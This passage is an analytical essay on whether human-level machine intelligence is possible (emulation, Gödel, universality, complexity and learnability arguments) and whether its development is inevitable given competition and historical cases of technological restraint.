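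The law can therefore decide whether an agent may sign for a delivery, but not whether someone wrongs it by switching it off. The difference would become urgent if anyone built an AGI of Deutsch's kind, because software is easy to copy. He asks what should happen if a rogue programmer created billions of different AGIs, and whether they would all get the vote. Under Leibo and his colleagues' approach, a legislature could let them make contracts but not vote. Deutsch could not accept that so easily, because on his view the country would be denying the vote to billions of people.

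## Whether human-level machine intelligence is possible

Whether billions of AGIs should vote needs an answer only if AGI can be built. "Can" could refer to what is logically possible, physically possible, or feasible in practice. A perpetual motion machine involves no contradiction, but the laws of physics forbid it. Copying the Great Pyramid one atom at a time would break no law of physics, but it would take far too long. Most arguments that human-level machine intelligence is possible are about physical possibility. The human brain supports these arguments because it is a physical object that already has human-level intelligence.

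Chalmers gives two of the main arguments that human-level machine intelligence is possible, one from copying the brain and one from evolution, and Deutsch gives a third. Chalmers defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and he measures intelligence only by what a system does or is disposed to do. This definition doesn't require consciousness or understanding, so Searle could accept that AI in this sense is possible without giving up his Chinese room argument. The possibility still matters, because machines that behaved intelligently enough would transform the world whether or not they had minds.

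### Emulating a brain

The emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, unless something stops people from using this capacity, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart do. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate behaviour. The third premise follows almost automatically from that definition, since an emulation of a competent adult would do roughly what a competent adult does.

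The claim that people will be able to emulate a brain is harder to defend. Chalmers reasons that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, down to the smallest parts. That may be true in principle, but it would be far too slow to be practical. A brain contains roughly 10^26 atoms. Suppose a computer performs 10^18 operations a second, about as many as the largest supercomputers of the early 2020s, and needs only one operation to update each atom. Updating every atom once would take about three years. Atoms move so fast that simulating one second of thought would require updating every atom about 10^15 times, which would take more than 200,000 times the age of the universe.

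A coarser emulation would need much less computation. A brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 10^14 connections between them. If each connection needed a thousand updates a second, and each update took one operation, the same computer could run the emulation in real time with most of its capacity left over. But nobody knows whether this level of detail is enough. Seth's point that neurons interact with the body's metabolism is one reason to doubt it. Somebody would also have to record all the connections. Researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

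One can also deny that the brain is a machine. A dualist may hold that something nonphysical affects what the brain does, and that no machine could reproduce that effect. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this strong form of it. Even if consciousness helps to produce behaviour, he finds little reason to think that an emulation could not reproduce its role. He adds that people know too little about the brain to consider the question settled.

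### Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem that Kurt Gödel had published in 1931 to argue that no machine could be equivalent to a human mind. The theorem covers any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. For any such set, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence, G, that in effect means "these axioms do not prove this sentence". If the axioms proved G, they would also prove that G is provable from them, which contradicts G. Because the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove G, so G is true.

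Lucas's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer that proves theorems follows fixed rules, so it is equivalent to some set of axioms and has its own sentence G.
2. If the computer is consistent, it cannot prove G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. The human mind is therefore not equivalent to that computer, or to any other.

Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) calls the argument from Gödel's theorem the most mathematically rigorous one against computational theories of mind. The theorem is rigorous, but it doesn't include the claim that mathematicians can see that G is true. A mathematician can prove only that G is true if the axioms are consistent, and the computer can usually prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the axioms are consistent, which would be very hard to know about a program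 complicated enough to imitate a person. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. The logician Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were sound until 1902, when Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in a letter to him.

People also have blind spots of the same kind. In an early reply to Lucas, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley used a sentence much like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but nobody concludes that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

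The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument further and drew a different conclusion. The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that, for Penrose, human thinking may be a computational process in some sense, but not one an ordinary computer could carry out. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that follow no algorithm.

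Chalmers answers that an artificial system need not be a classical computer, or a computer at all. If the brain is a mechanical system that uses special quantum processes, engineers could perhaps build another system that uses them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that the brain does not think by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies that a machine need not think that way either, and mentions neural networks as an alternative. Today's language models are neural networks. Lucas himself allowed that engineers might make something so complicated that his argument no longer applied to it, but he wrote that they would then have created a mind rather than a machine.

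This answer keeps AI possible but implies that it would take longer to build. If Penrose were right, the companies now filling warehouses with ordinary chips would be buying the wrong equipment, and the right equipment might have to wait for new physics. Still, very little human work involves recognising the truth of one's own Gödel sentence. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem ran on ordinary chips, and their proof passed a checker that follows fixed rules. Their success doesn't refute Penrose, but it suggests that the limit he describes has little bearing on most of what people want machines to do.

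### The argument from universality

Deutsch does not think special hardware is needed. In his Aeon essay he argues that the laws of physics already guarantee that an AGI is possible:

1. The brain is a physical object, so everything it does obeys the laws of physics.
2. With enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can emulate any physical object in as much detail as anyone likes.
3. Some program would therefore make a computer do everything that a brain does.
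4. Thinking is one of the things a brain does.
5. Some program would therefore make a computer think.

The second premise is the universality of computation. According to Deutsch, the computing pioneers Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace first guessed at it in the 19th century, and he proved it in the 1980s using quantum theory. His proof concerns a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can compute anything a quantum computer can, though it may need vastly more time.

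Penrose would reject this premise. He expects a future theory combining quantum mechanics with gravity to include processes that no computer can simulate, and a proof about the physical world is only as reliable as the physics it assumes. But his objection depends on undiscovered physics and on the brain making use of it, while Deutsch's argument needs only known physics.

Searle would reject the final step for the same reason he gives in his Chinese room argument. Deutsch's conclusion is therefore stronger than Chalmers's and easier to reject.

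Universality, like Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines, doesn't help anyone find the right program. For example, a program that prints the best novel anyone will write in the next hundred years certainly exists, since it need only contain the text and an instruction to print it. It is probably no more than a few megabytes long, but nobody can write it now. Deutsch accepts that nobody yet knows how to write an AGI program either. He thinks programmers lack a philosophical theory of how people create explanations, and that faster computers will not supply one.

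### Whether complex systems defeat the engineers

An engineer might accept all of this physics and still believe that no one will ever manage it. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, agree that the brain obeys the laws of physics. They argue that it is too complex for mathematics to model:

1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
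2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. Such an emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. An AGI is therefore impossible.

By "impossible" they mean that it will never happen, and they say the same of machines with the general intelligence of a crow. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Turbulent water is one of their simplest examples of a complex system. The behaviour of such a system depends on more of its history than the last step or two, and averaging over space and time loses information about it. They say that getting around the problem would take a greater discovery than calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that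 no such advance would come.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse the claim that no currently known method can model complex systems with the claim that no such method could exist. Their evidence supports the first claim, but their conclusion needs the second. They mention the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it eventually stops, as an example of something mathematically impossible. But Turing proved that result by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that a program that can do this exists. Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction from the assumption that somebody finds a better model of the brain. The opinions of Feynman and Heisenberg don't prove impossibility either, since mathematicians before Newton could have been just as sure that nobody would invent calculus.

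It would be unfair to demand a mathematical proof from people who say AGI is impossible if they had a law of nature that excluded it. Nobody can prove by logic alone that perpetual motion is impossible, but the laws that exclude it are among the best tested in science. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel point out, in a passage that both sides quote, that known science contains no comparable law against AGI.

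Rapaport also doubts that anyone needs such an accurate model. Human drivers are imperfect, so a self-driving car can be useful if it has fewer serious accidents than they do, even if it has some that they wouldn't have. People's brains also differ, and an AGI only has to fall within the human range. Simplified models may even be necessary, because a creature that took account of everything around it would never act.

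Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an approximate model will fail, because its errors grow exponentially. They are right that this ruins prediction in many complex systems, but an emulation can drift away from the original and still behave like it. For example, we can generate a series by starting with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replacing it with 4x(1 − x). Starting at 0.3 gives 0.84, 0.54, then 0.99. Starting at 0.300001 gives almost the same numbers at first, but after about 20 steps the two series no longer match. Yet about half the numbers in each series are above 0.5, and nobody who saw only the numbers could tell which series was the original. Similarly, an emulation of a lawyer's brain might soon be thinking about something different from the lawyer and still give good legal advice.

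The premise that engineers must emulate the human nervous system has also become much harder to believe. Language models don't emulate a brain in any detail, yet in five-minute conversations judges took GPT-4.5 for a human more often than not. Rapaport says that Landgrebe and Smith treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and think it impossible even to begin to collect enough data to train a network that would respond appropriately in any conversation. Five minutes of chat is not mastery, but their argument from complexity should apply to short conversations too, since these depend on context, shared knowledge and the speakers' intentions just as longer ones do.

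Rapaport's reply shows that the argument it answers does not prove AGI impossible, but it does not show that AGI is possible. In 2024 he thought that language models only appeared to understand and had no real ability to remember, reason or plan. He argued that nobody had shown these abilities to be beyond a computer.

### What evolution shows

Chalmers's other argument doesn't depend on copying a brain:

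1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, unless something stops them, there will be AI before long.

The argument for the second premise is that if evolution could produce intelligence without any intelligence or foresight of its own, designers who know what they are looking for should produce it much faster. Chalmers restates the first premise as the claim that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", to rule out divine help and the like.

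The most interesting difficulty is that human intelligence may have evolved by luck. Suppose intelligent life appears on only one in 10^20 planets with life. Everyone who thinks about the question would live on one of those planets and see that evolution had produced intelligence there, just as they would if it did so on every second planet. Human existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Octopuses and crows are somewhat better evidence, because they evolved their problem-solving abilities on separate branches of the evolutionary tree, but neither reached human level.

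Even if evolution needed a lot of luck to produce the human brain, engineers would need less, because they can examine the brain and learn from the enormous quantity of text that people have written. This reply makes the evolutionary argument depend partly on the emulation argument, since it assumes that engineers can learn enough from these sources to build a machine with human-level intelligence.

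The amount of computation required is a more serious objection to any plan to repeat evolution on a computer. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, and insects have existed for about 400 million years. Even if simulating an insect's nervous system took only a million operations a second, simulating all of them for that long would take about 10^41 operations. The computer in the earlier example would need about four million billion years to simulate the insects alone.

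Designers would not have to repeat all this. Most of those insects contributed nothing to human intelligence, and evolution selects for having surviving offspring, which rarely requires cleverness. A programmer can select directly for skill at a task and discard failures within seconds, though nobody knows how much work this would save. Evolution also produced bacteria without foresight, and when Chalmers wrote, biologists could not build a bacterium from its chemical ingredients. So if evolution made something, it is physically possible, but people may not be able to make it soon.

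Chalmers acknowledged that every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that its pioneers' predictions had repeatedly failed, though many were reasonable at the time. He still thought that on balance the arguments favoured eventual success. Besides emulation and artificial evolution, he listed direct programming, which he thought unlikely to work, and machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from experience.

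### A theorem about learning from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, claim to have proved that machine learning, the method behind today's AI, cannot produce human-like intelligence in practice. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) accepts that thinking may be a form of computation and that a machine could in principle do it, but denies that anyone could find the right program in a reasonable time.

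They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to make a program that behaves like a person. She can observe as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. The data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They call her task AI-by-Learning. Within a limit on the program's length, she has to find a program A such that:

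Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, described by a string of n bits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and |B| is how many there are.
- Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s.
- A(s) is what the program does in that situation.
- ε(n) is the margin by which it must beat chance. It may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 ÷ n^d for some fixed number d.

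This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show any of 10 of them. A program that acts at random would be right 1 percent of the time. If situations are 100 bits long and the margin is 1 ÷ n², Dr. Ingenia's program needs to be right only 1.01 percent of the time. She also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

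Van Rooij and colleagues prove that AI-by-Learning is nevertheless intractable. A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². If the number of steps grows like 2^n, small cases may be easy but larger ones quickly become hopeless. At 10^18 steps a second, 2^50 steps take about a thousandth of a second, and 2^100 take about 40,000 years. By contrast, 100² is only 10,000. Their result is that AI-by-Learning is "NP-hard", which means at least as hard as a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe to be intractable. (That belief is unproven, as Guerzhoy notes.)

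The proof works by comparison with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each a string of n bits labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. This can be hard even though the two cases are so different. If the labels came from a good cipher, they would look random to anyone without the key, but a short program containing the key would predict them all. The intractability of Perfect-vs-Chance follows from a hardness result that Hirahara had already proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022).

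The comparison goes like this:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Run it many times, and test each resulting program on new examples.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, a perfect program exists. If none does, there is almost certainly no such program.
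5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if that problem is intractable.
6. Dr. Ingenia therefore has no such method.

The repetition in step 3 makes up for unreliable methods. If each run has only a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1 percent.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately. They attribute apparent successes to weak tests, and expect rigorous tests to reveal the difference. They also argue that engineers cannot avoid the theorem by building one mental ability at a time, because if making and combining the parts were feasible, making the whole would be feasible too.

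### Guerzhoy's refutation

The weak point is step 2, where the method receives data that have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues use the same symbol for the pattern of human behaviour when they introduce the problem, but for any pattern that a fast process could generate when they give the proof. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the labels from Perfect-vs-Chance.

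The proof is valid if Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on every such pattern, but the theorem does not apply if the method has to work only on human behaviour. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn everything that a fast program can do. Computer scientists have known the outline of this result since the 1980s. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, it concerns all possible problems rather than the ones people face.

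Human behaviour is highly structured. A person playing chess nearly always makes a legal move, which excludes most possible mappings from positions to moves. The situations people respond to are structured too. Photographs of the real world, for example, look very different from random dots. A learner can have an inductive bias that suits this structure, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a bias.

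Guerzhoy tests the reasoning on a problem machines have already solved. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labelled with what it shows. If we replace "human-like behaviour" with "labelling ImageNet photographs" throughout the proof, every step looks as good as before, because none of them uses any fact about human beings. The conclusion would then be that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. One could also use the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is one of the easiest things to learn.

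Proofs of intractability concern the worst case, so an intractable problem can still have easy cases. Timetabling, for example, is intractable in general, but schools draw up timetables every summer. A proof that human-like AI is infeasible would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that it is one of the easy ones.

One possible repair to the proof relies on people's ability to follow arbitrary instructions. A person can encrypt a message by hand with a secret key, so human behaviour includes patterns that nobody could learn from examples. Guerzhoy answers that learning may be much easier if the data include the person's intermediate steps, and that the task is unnatural if the data leave out the key. One could also reply that other people couldn't predict the encrypted message either, so a machine that failed to do so would not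 fall short of human level.

The proof also doesn't establish how large n has to be before the task becomes infeasible. It shows how the required computation grows in the worst case, while human-level performance is a fixed target. Van Rooij and colleagues say that situations of real human complexity are large enough to require an astronomical amount of computation, but this is an empirical claim that the theorem provides no number to support. Their forecast about the next few decades therefore doesn't follow from the theorem, even without Guerzhoy's objection.

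In 2026, Guerzhoy added another argument from evolution, a physical process that produced beings with human-level language. If no physical process can feasibly do that, then either the supposedly intractable problems have fast solutions after all, or something extremely improbable happened on Earth. He finds the first easier to believe. A less dramatic explanation is that making a mind with human abilities is not one of the intractable problems.

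Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct answer to Guerzhoy's refutation. The closest they come is to stress that the proof covers only patterns that a fast process could generate, which excludes some impossible cases. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes far too little, since fast processes can also generate nonsense that no human would produce. His refutation, which appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, stands unless they can show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as a cipher. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which van Rooij and Guest published the same year and Radboud University has publicised, still calls AI systems decoys and cites the 2024 paper in support.

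### Which route, and when

Each of these objections would rule out some routes to human-level AI but leave others open. If Penrose is right, ordinary computers can't reach human level, but machines of another kind might. If van Rooij and colleagues were right, nobody could learn the program from examples of behaviour, but someone could still build an emulation from a brain scan, which contains a lot of information that behaviour does not reveal. A critic has to rule out every route to show that no machine could ever reach human level. Strong dualism might do that, and Landgrebe and Smith try to, but there isn't enough evidence for either position. So it is reasonable to believe that human-level machine intelligence, in the sense of human-level performance, is possible by some route at some time.

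The arguments that human-level AI is possible are much less useful for predicting when it will arrive. In 2010 Chalmers thought it more likely than not before 2100, but wrote that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He also believed that most neuroscientists considered the popular estimates for brain emulation too optimistic. None of these judgments came from the premises about machines and evolution, which would have been just as plausible in 1950.

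Sixteen years later, Chen and colleagues argue that language models already have human-level intelligence, which they, like Chalmers, judge by behaviour. Even if they are wrong, machines have come much closer to that level than Chalmers expected, through machine learning rather than by emulating a brain or repeating evolution.

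## From possible to inevitable

Even if human-level machine intelligence is possible, nobody has to build it. People walked on the Moon from 1969 until December 1972, and nobody went back for the next fifty years. The rockets had worked, but governments no longer wanted to pay for them.

The step from "people can build AGI" to "people will build AGI" requires further premises about motive, means and time. Somebody must want AGI enough to pay for it, and must have the money, chips and knowledge to build it. They must also keep that motive and those means until they finish, without being stopped. These premises concern politics and economics, so the emulation and evolutionary arguments do not support them.

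### Four strengths of claim

People who call AGI inevitable may be making claims of very different strength.

| Claim | Meaning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible | Some route to it breaks no law of nature | A law or proof that excludes every route |
| AGI is likely | It will probably exist by some stated date | Evidence that it is too hard, or that people will stop it |
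| AGI is inevitable unless stopped | People will build it if nothing keeps them from using their abilities | Centuries of free, well-funded effort that get nowhere |
| AGI is inevitable whatever anyone does | No choice open to people would prevent it | One feasible course of action that would prevent it |

Something can be inevitable unless stopped and still be unlikely. A glass that rolls off a table will hit the floor unless somebody catches it, but a good juggler standing nearby will probably catch it. So anyone who says that AGI is inevitable unless stopped still has to estimate how likely people are to stop it. Many speakers argue only that AGI is inevitable unless stopped, then talk as if they had shown that nobody could stop it.

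### What Chalmers leaves open

Chalmers makes only the conditional claim. He reasons that if people have the capacity to do something, are sufficiently motivated and are in reasonably favourable circumstances, they will do it. His defeaters are therefore of two kinds. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters include disinclination and active prevention by legal, financial or military means. (He presumably has humanity as a whole in mind, since a company that soldiers shut down has not lost its own motive.)

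Chalmers predicts AGI "absent defeaters", and the prediction is not trivial because he does not count everything that might prevent AGI as a defeater. If engineers worked for five centuries with plenty of money and failed because the problem was too hard, there would have been no defeater and he would be wrong. He admits that some cases are unclear. A shortage of energy, for instance, might keep people from using their capacity to build AGI, or it might show that they never had it.

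The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might destroy humanity first. In his reply to critics, Chalmers wrote "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and said he was happy with the conditional conclusion. He could not prove that there would be no defeaters, and he thought motivational ones were the most likely. But he doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he raised the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

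### Harris's two doors

The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris (2016), in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk at a TED conference, told people who doubted that superintelligent AI was possible, "much less inevitable", that they must reject at least one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
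3. People are nowhere near the summit of intelligence.

Many sceptics could accept the assumption that intelligence comes from information processing. Pinker, who calls general intelligence a meaningless concept, agrees that brains achieve intelligence through information, computation and control. The assumption that intelligence can exceed the human level matters only for machines that surpass people, since a machine could match people even if no higher level were possible.

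The argument therefore depends mostly on continued improvement. Harris says that the rate doesn't matter, because any progress will eventually bring machines to human level. This holds only if the gains don't shrink too fast. If returns diminish in the way that worries Chalmers, a machine could improve forever without reaching human level.

Harris also imagines humanity in front of two doors. Behind one, progress in hardware and software stops permanently, which he thinks would take a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation. Behind the other, people keep improving their machines until the machines surpass them. He leaves out the possibility that people keep improving machines for particular jobs, as Drexler recommends, but refuse to build a general agent, much as doctors have improved medicine for decades without cloning people.

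Harris says that people will build general intelligence "unless we are interrupted", and a little later that the train has left the station and "there's no brake to pull". The second claim is much stronger, and his only argument for it is that intelligence is extremely valuable. That is a good reason to expect people to want AI, but people also value staying alive, and Harris himself thinks AI could kill them. He ends by proposing something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race and build the machines safely, so he evidently thinks people can still choose how AI arrives, if not whether it does.

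### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a more general principle, the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases.

The idea is that today's research priorities affect the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually arrive. As instruments and knowledge improve, a neglected problem becomes easier, until a tiny effort is enough to solve it. In 1990, sequencing a human genome required an international consortium, and now a single laboratory can do it in a day.

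Bostrom points out two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continued. A ban on AGI that held permanently would be an example. The conjecture therefore assumes that no such ban will last, so it cannot be used to prove that none will.

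How plausible that is depends on how a ban's risk of collapse changes over time. Suppose every country agreed to ban AGI, and the agreement had a 5 percent chance of collapsing in each decade. It would have a 60 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. If the risk instead halved every decade as people got used to the ban, the agreement would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting forever.

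Cheaper computing, though, would increase the risk of someone breaking the ban. If training an AGI cost a billion dollars today and the cost halved every two years, it would cost about a million dollars in 20 years, and far more people could afford it. However, the price of computing falls because companies invest in better chips, and governments serious about a ban could restrict that investment too.

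The conjecture is also about capabilities, not particular machines. People might obtain the capability to automate all human work through a large collection of Drexler's services, without building a single system that did everything. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean people will use it in a particular way, or at all.

### The argument from simultaneous invention

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go further than Chalmers or Bostrom. Writing for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, they compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay it. Their argument is roughly this:

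1. Inventions appear soon after their prerequisites do, whoever happens to make them.
2. People cannot permanently forgo a technology that brings quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages and has no good substitute.
3. AI that replaces workers will have such advantages over AI that only helps them.
4. Somebody will therefore build it, and the only choice is whether to hurry or to wait for others.

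The main evidence for the first premise is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design the same day. Barnett and colleagues add that Hernán Cortés found irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a standing army in Mexico, although Aztec civilisation had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years. Kelly (2010) similarly concludes from simultaneous inventions that if history started again, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order.

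These cases show that few inventions depend on one particular inventor. The world would still have had telephones without Bell. But no government was trying to prevent the telephone, so the example doesn't show what happens when one does. The list also leaves out technologies that people could have developed but never did, which makes success look certain. Nobody can count those technologies because they left no patents.

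Ancient Mexico is also a counterexample of sorts. Its people made small wheeled figures but did not use wheels for transport, probably because they had no animals to pull carts. Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that this supports their view that incentives decide what people adopt. But then the claim that AGI is inevitable depends on incentives, some of which people can change.

The third premise rests on the economic pressure that Gwern described. In Mechanize's example, someone using a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. This is a strong reason to expect a great deal of automation, but it does not show that people would pay for the last few percent of it, such as replacing a priest or a football team.

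### Competition and the appearance of fate

Allan Dafoe, who now directs work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave a more careful account in academic work published in 2015. He tried to explain how technology can seem to drive history although only people make decisions. Historians who study a single invention closely find engineers arguing, changing their minds and choosing between designs, while those who study centuries find steady trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe thinks both are right about the scale they study.

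Competition is the link between possible and inevitable. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Dafoe recalled an old saying that technology merely opens a door. He answered that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Any group may ignore a new technology, but if a rival gains an advantage by adopting it, the group eventually has to adopt it too or lose resources to the rival. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, likewise argue that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion.

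Dafoe's main example is Japan. For more than two centuries its Tokugawa rulers kept out most foreign influence and restricted firearms. They brought gunmakers together under central control and paid them not to make guns. Some guns remained, since farmers used them against animals. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. Within about 15 years the old government had fallen, and Japan began to modernise as fast as it could.

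Competition can have this effect even if almost everyone would rather hold back. Suppose ten laboratories could build AGI, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of choosing not to. There is still a 65 percent chance that at least one will build it.

An agreement that bound all ten would change this, because their decisions would no longer be independent. Competition makes a technology hard to avoid only while the competitors fail to agree. Japan's policy failed because it bound only Japan. In a shorter chapter, also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom makes the same point about a whole society. If one country stops its own growth, others overtake it and can invade it or force it to reform. A single world government might be dreadful in other ways, but it would have no outside competitor.

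### Technologies that people restrained

Past attempts at restraint have had mixed results.

| Technology | What happened | Comparison with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Many countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, and there is no confirmed case of a cloned child | AI pays much sooner, and "AGI" is harder to define in a law |
| Biological weapons | A 1972 treaty banned them, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme | The treaty had no inspectors; large data centres are harder to hide than laboratories |
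| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them; South Africa built six and dismantled them | Both offer military power, but AI also has countless civilian uses |
| Strong encryption | The US government tried to restrict it in the 1990s and gave up as the software spread | Finished AI models can spread as software too |

Human cloning is the best evidence that restraint is possible. Rival countries with different religions and political systems all held back, without a world government to make them. Barnett and colleagues accept that it looks like a counterexample, but reply that cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation and would take decades or longer to give anyone a meaningful advantage. This seems right, since a cloned child takes as long as any other to grow up and no army or company has a pressing need for one.

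A ban on cloning also has a clear object, the birth of a cloned child. Nobody can point to the day a model becomes an AGI, as the arguments about GPT-6 Astra showed, so a law would have to forbid something more definite, such as training runs above a certain size. But AI is easier to control in another respect. A clinic could attempt cloning with a few skilled staff, whereas companies train the most capable models in enormous data centres, with advanced chips that very few factories can make.

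Barnett and colleagues think the restriction of nuclear power in the United States shows little, because coal, gas and other fuels do the same job. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, because nothing else can do what the weapons do, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. That is true, but many more countries with the necessary skills, such as Germany and Japan, have not. The record shows that nobody prevented the weapons from being developed, but treaties, alliances and inspections kept most countries from having them.

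It is hard to find a technology with quick, overwhelming advantages that the whole world has given up, which gives some support to Mechanize's second premise. But there have been few such technologies, and a handful of cases can hardly establish that restraint always fails. One could also protect the premise from any counterexample by deciding afterwards that whatever people gave up must not have been advantageous enough. Barnett and colleagues avoid this in the case of cloning by giving independent reasons for that judgment.

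### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Some critics object less to the evidence that AGI is inevitable than to the effect of saying so. Dafoe summarises their view as being that calling AGI foreordained deprives citizens of the agency to imagine something else. Hanna and Bender make a related complaint about executives and investors. *Technocalvinism*, whose title alludes to the doctrine of predestination, is Drago's reply to a Mechanize essay that ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others.

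A belief can be harmful and true, so this objection cannot refute the prediction by itself. Dafoe replies that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of what is possible, or they will waste their efforts where the pressure against them is strongest. But sometimes the prediction affects the outcome. Imagine that two companies are deciding whether to build AGI, and that each values the results like this:

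| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We build | 3 | 2 |

Both companies would prefer that neither built it. If a company sees a 25 percent chance that its rival will build it, holding back is worth 3 on average and building is worth 2.75, so it holds back. If it sees a 50 percent chance, holding back is worth 2 and building is worth 2.5, so it builds. A speaker who persuades both companies that AGI is inevitable can therefore lead them to build a machine that neither wanted.

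If being the only builder were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would do better to build no matter what its rival did, and encouraging talk would make no difference. The companies would need something that changed those values, such as inspections and heavy penalties. So the critics' objection is strongest when people hold back only if they trust others to do the same. The West Point staff's reasoning suggests that such mistrust is part of the problem, though the prospect of getting ahead is clearly another part.

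### Choices in 2026

Governments have begun to propose agreements that could create such trust. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

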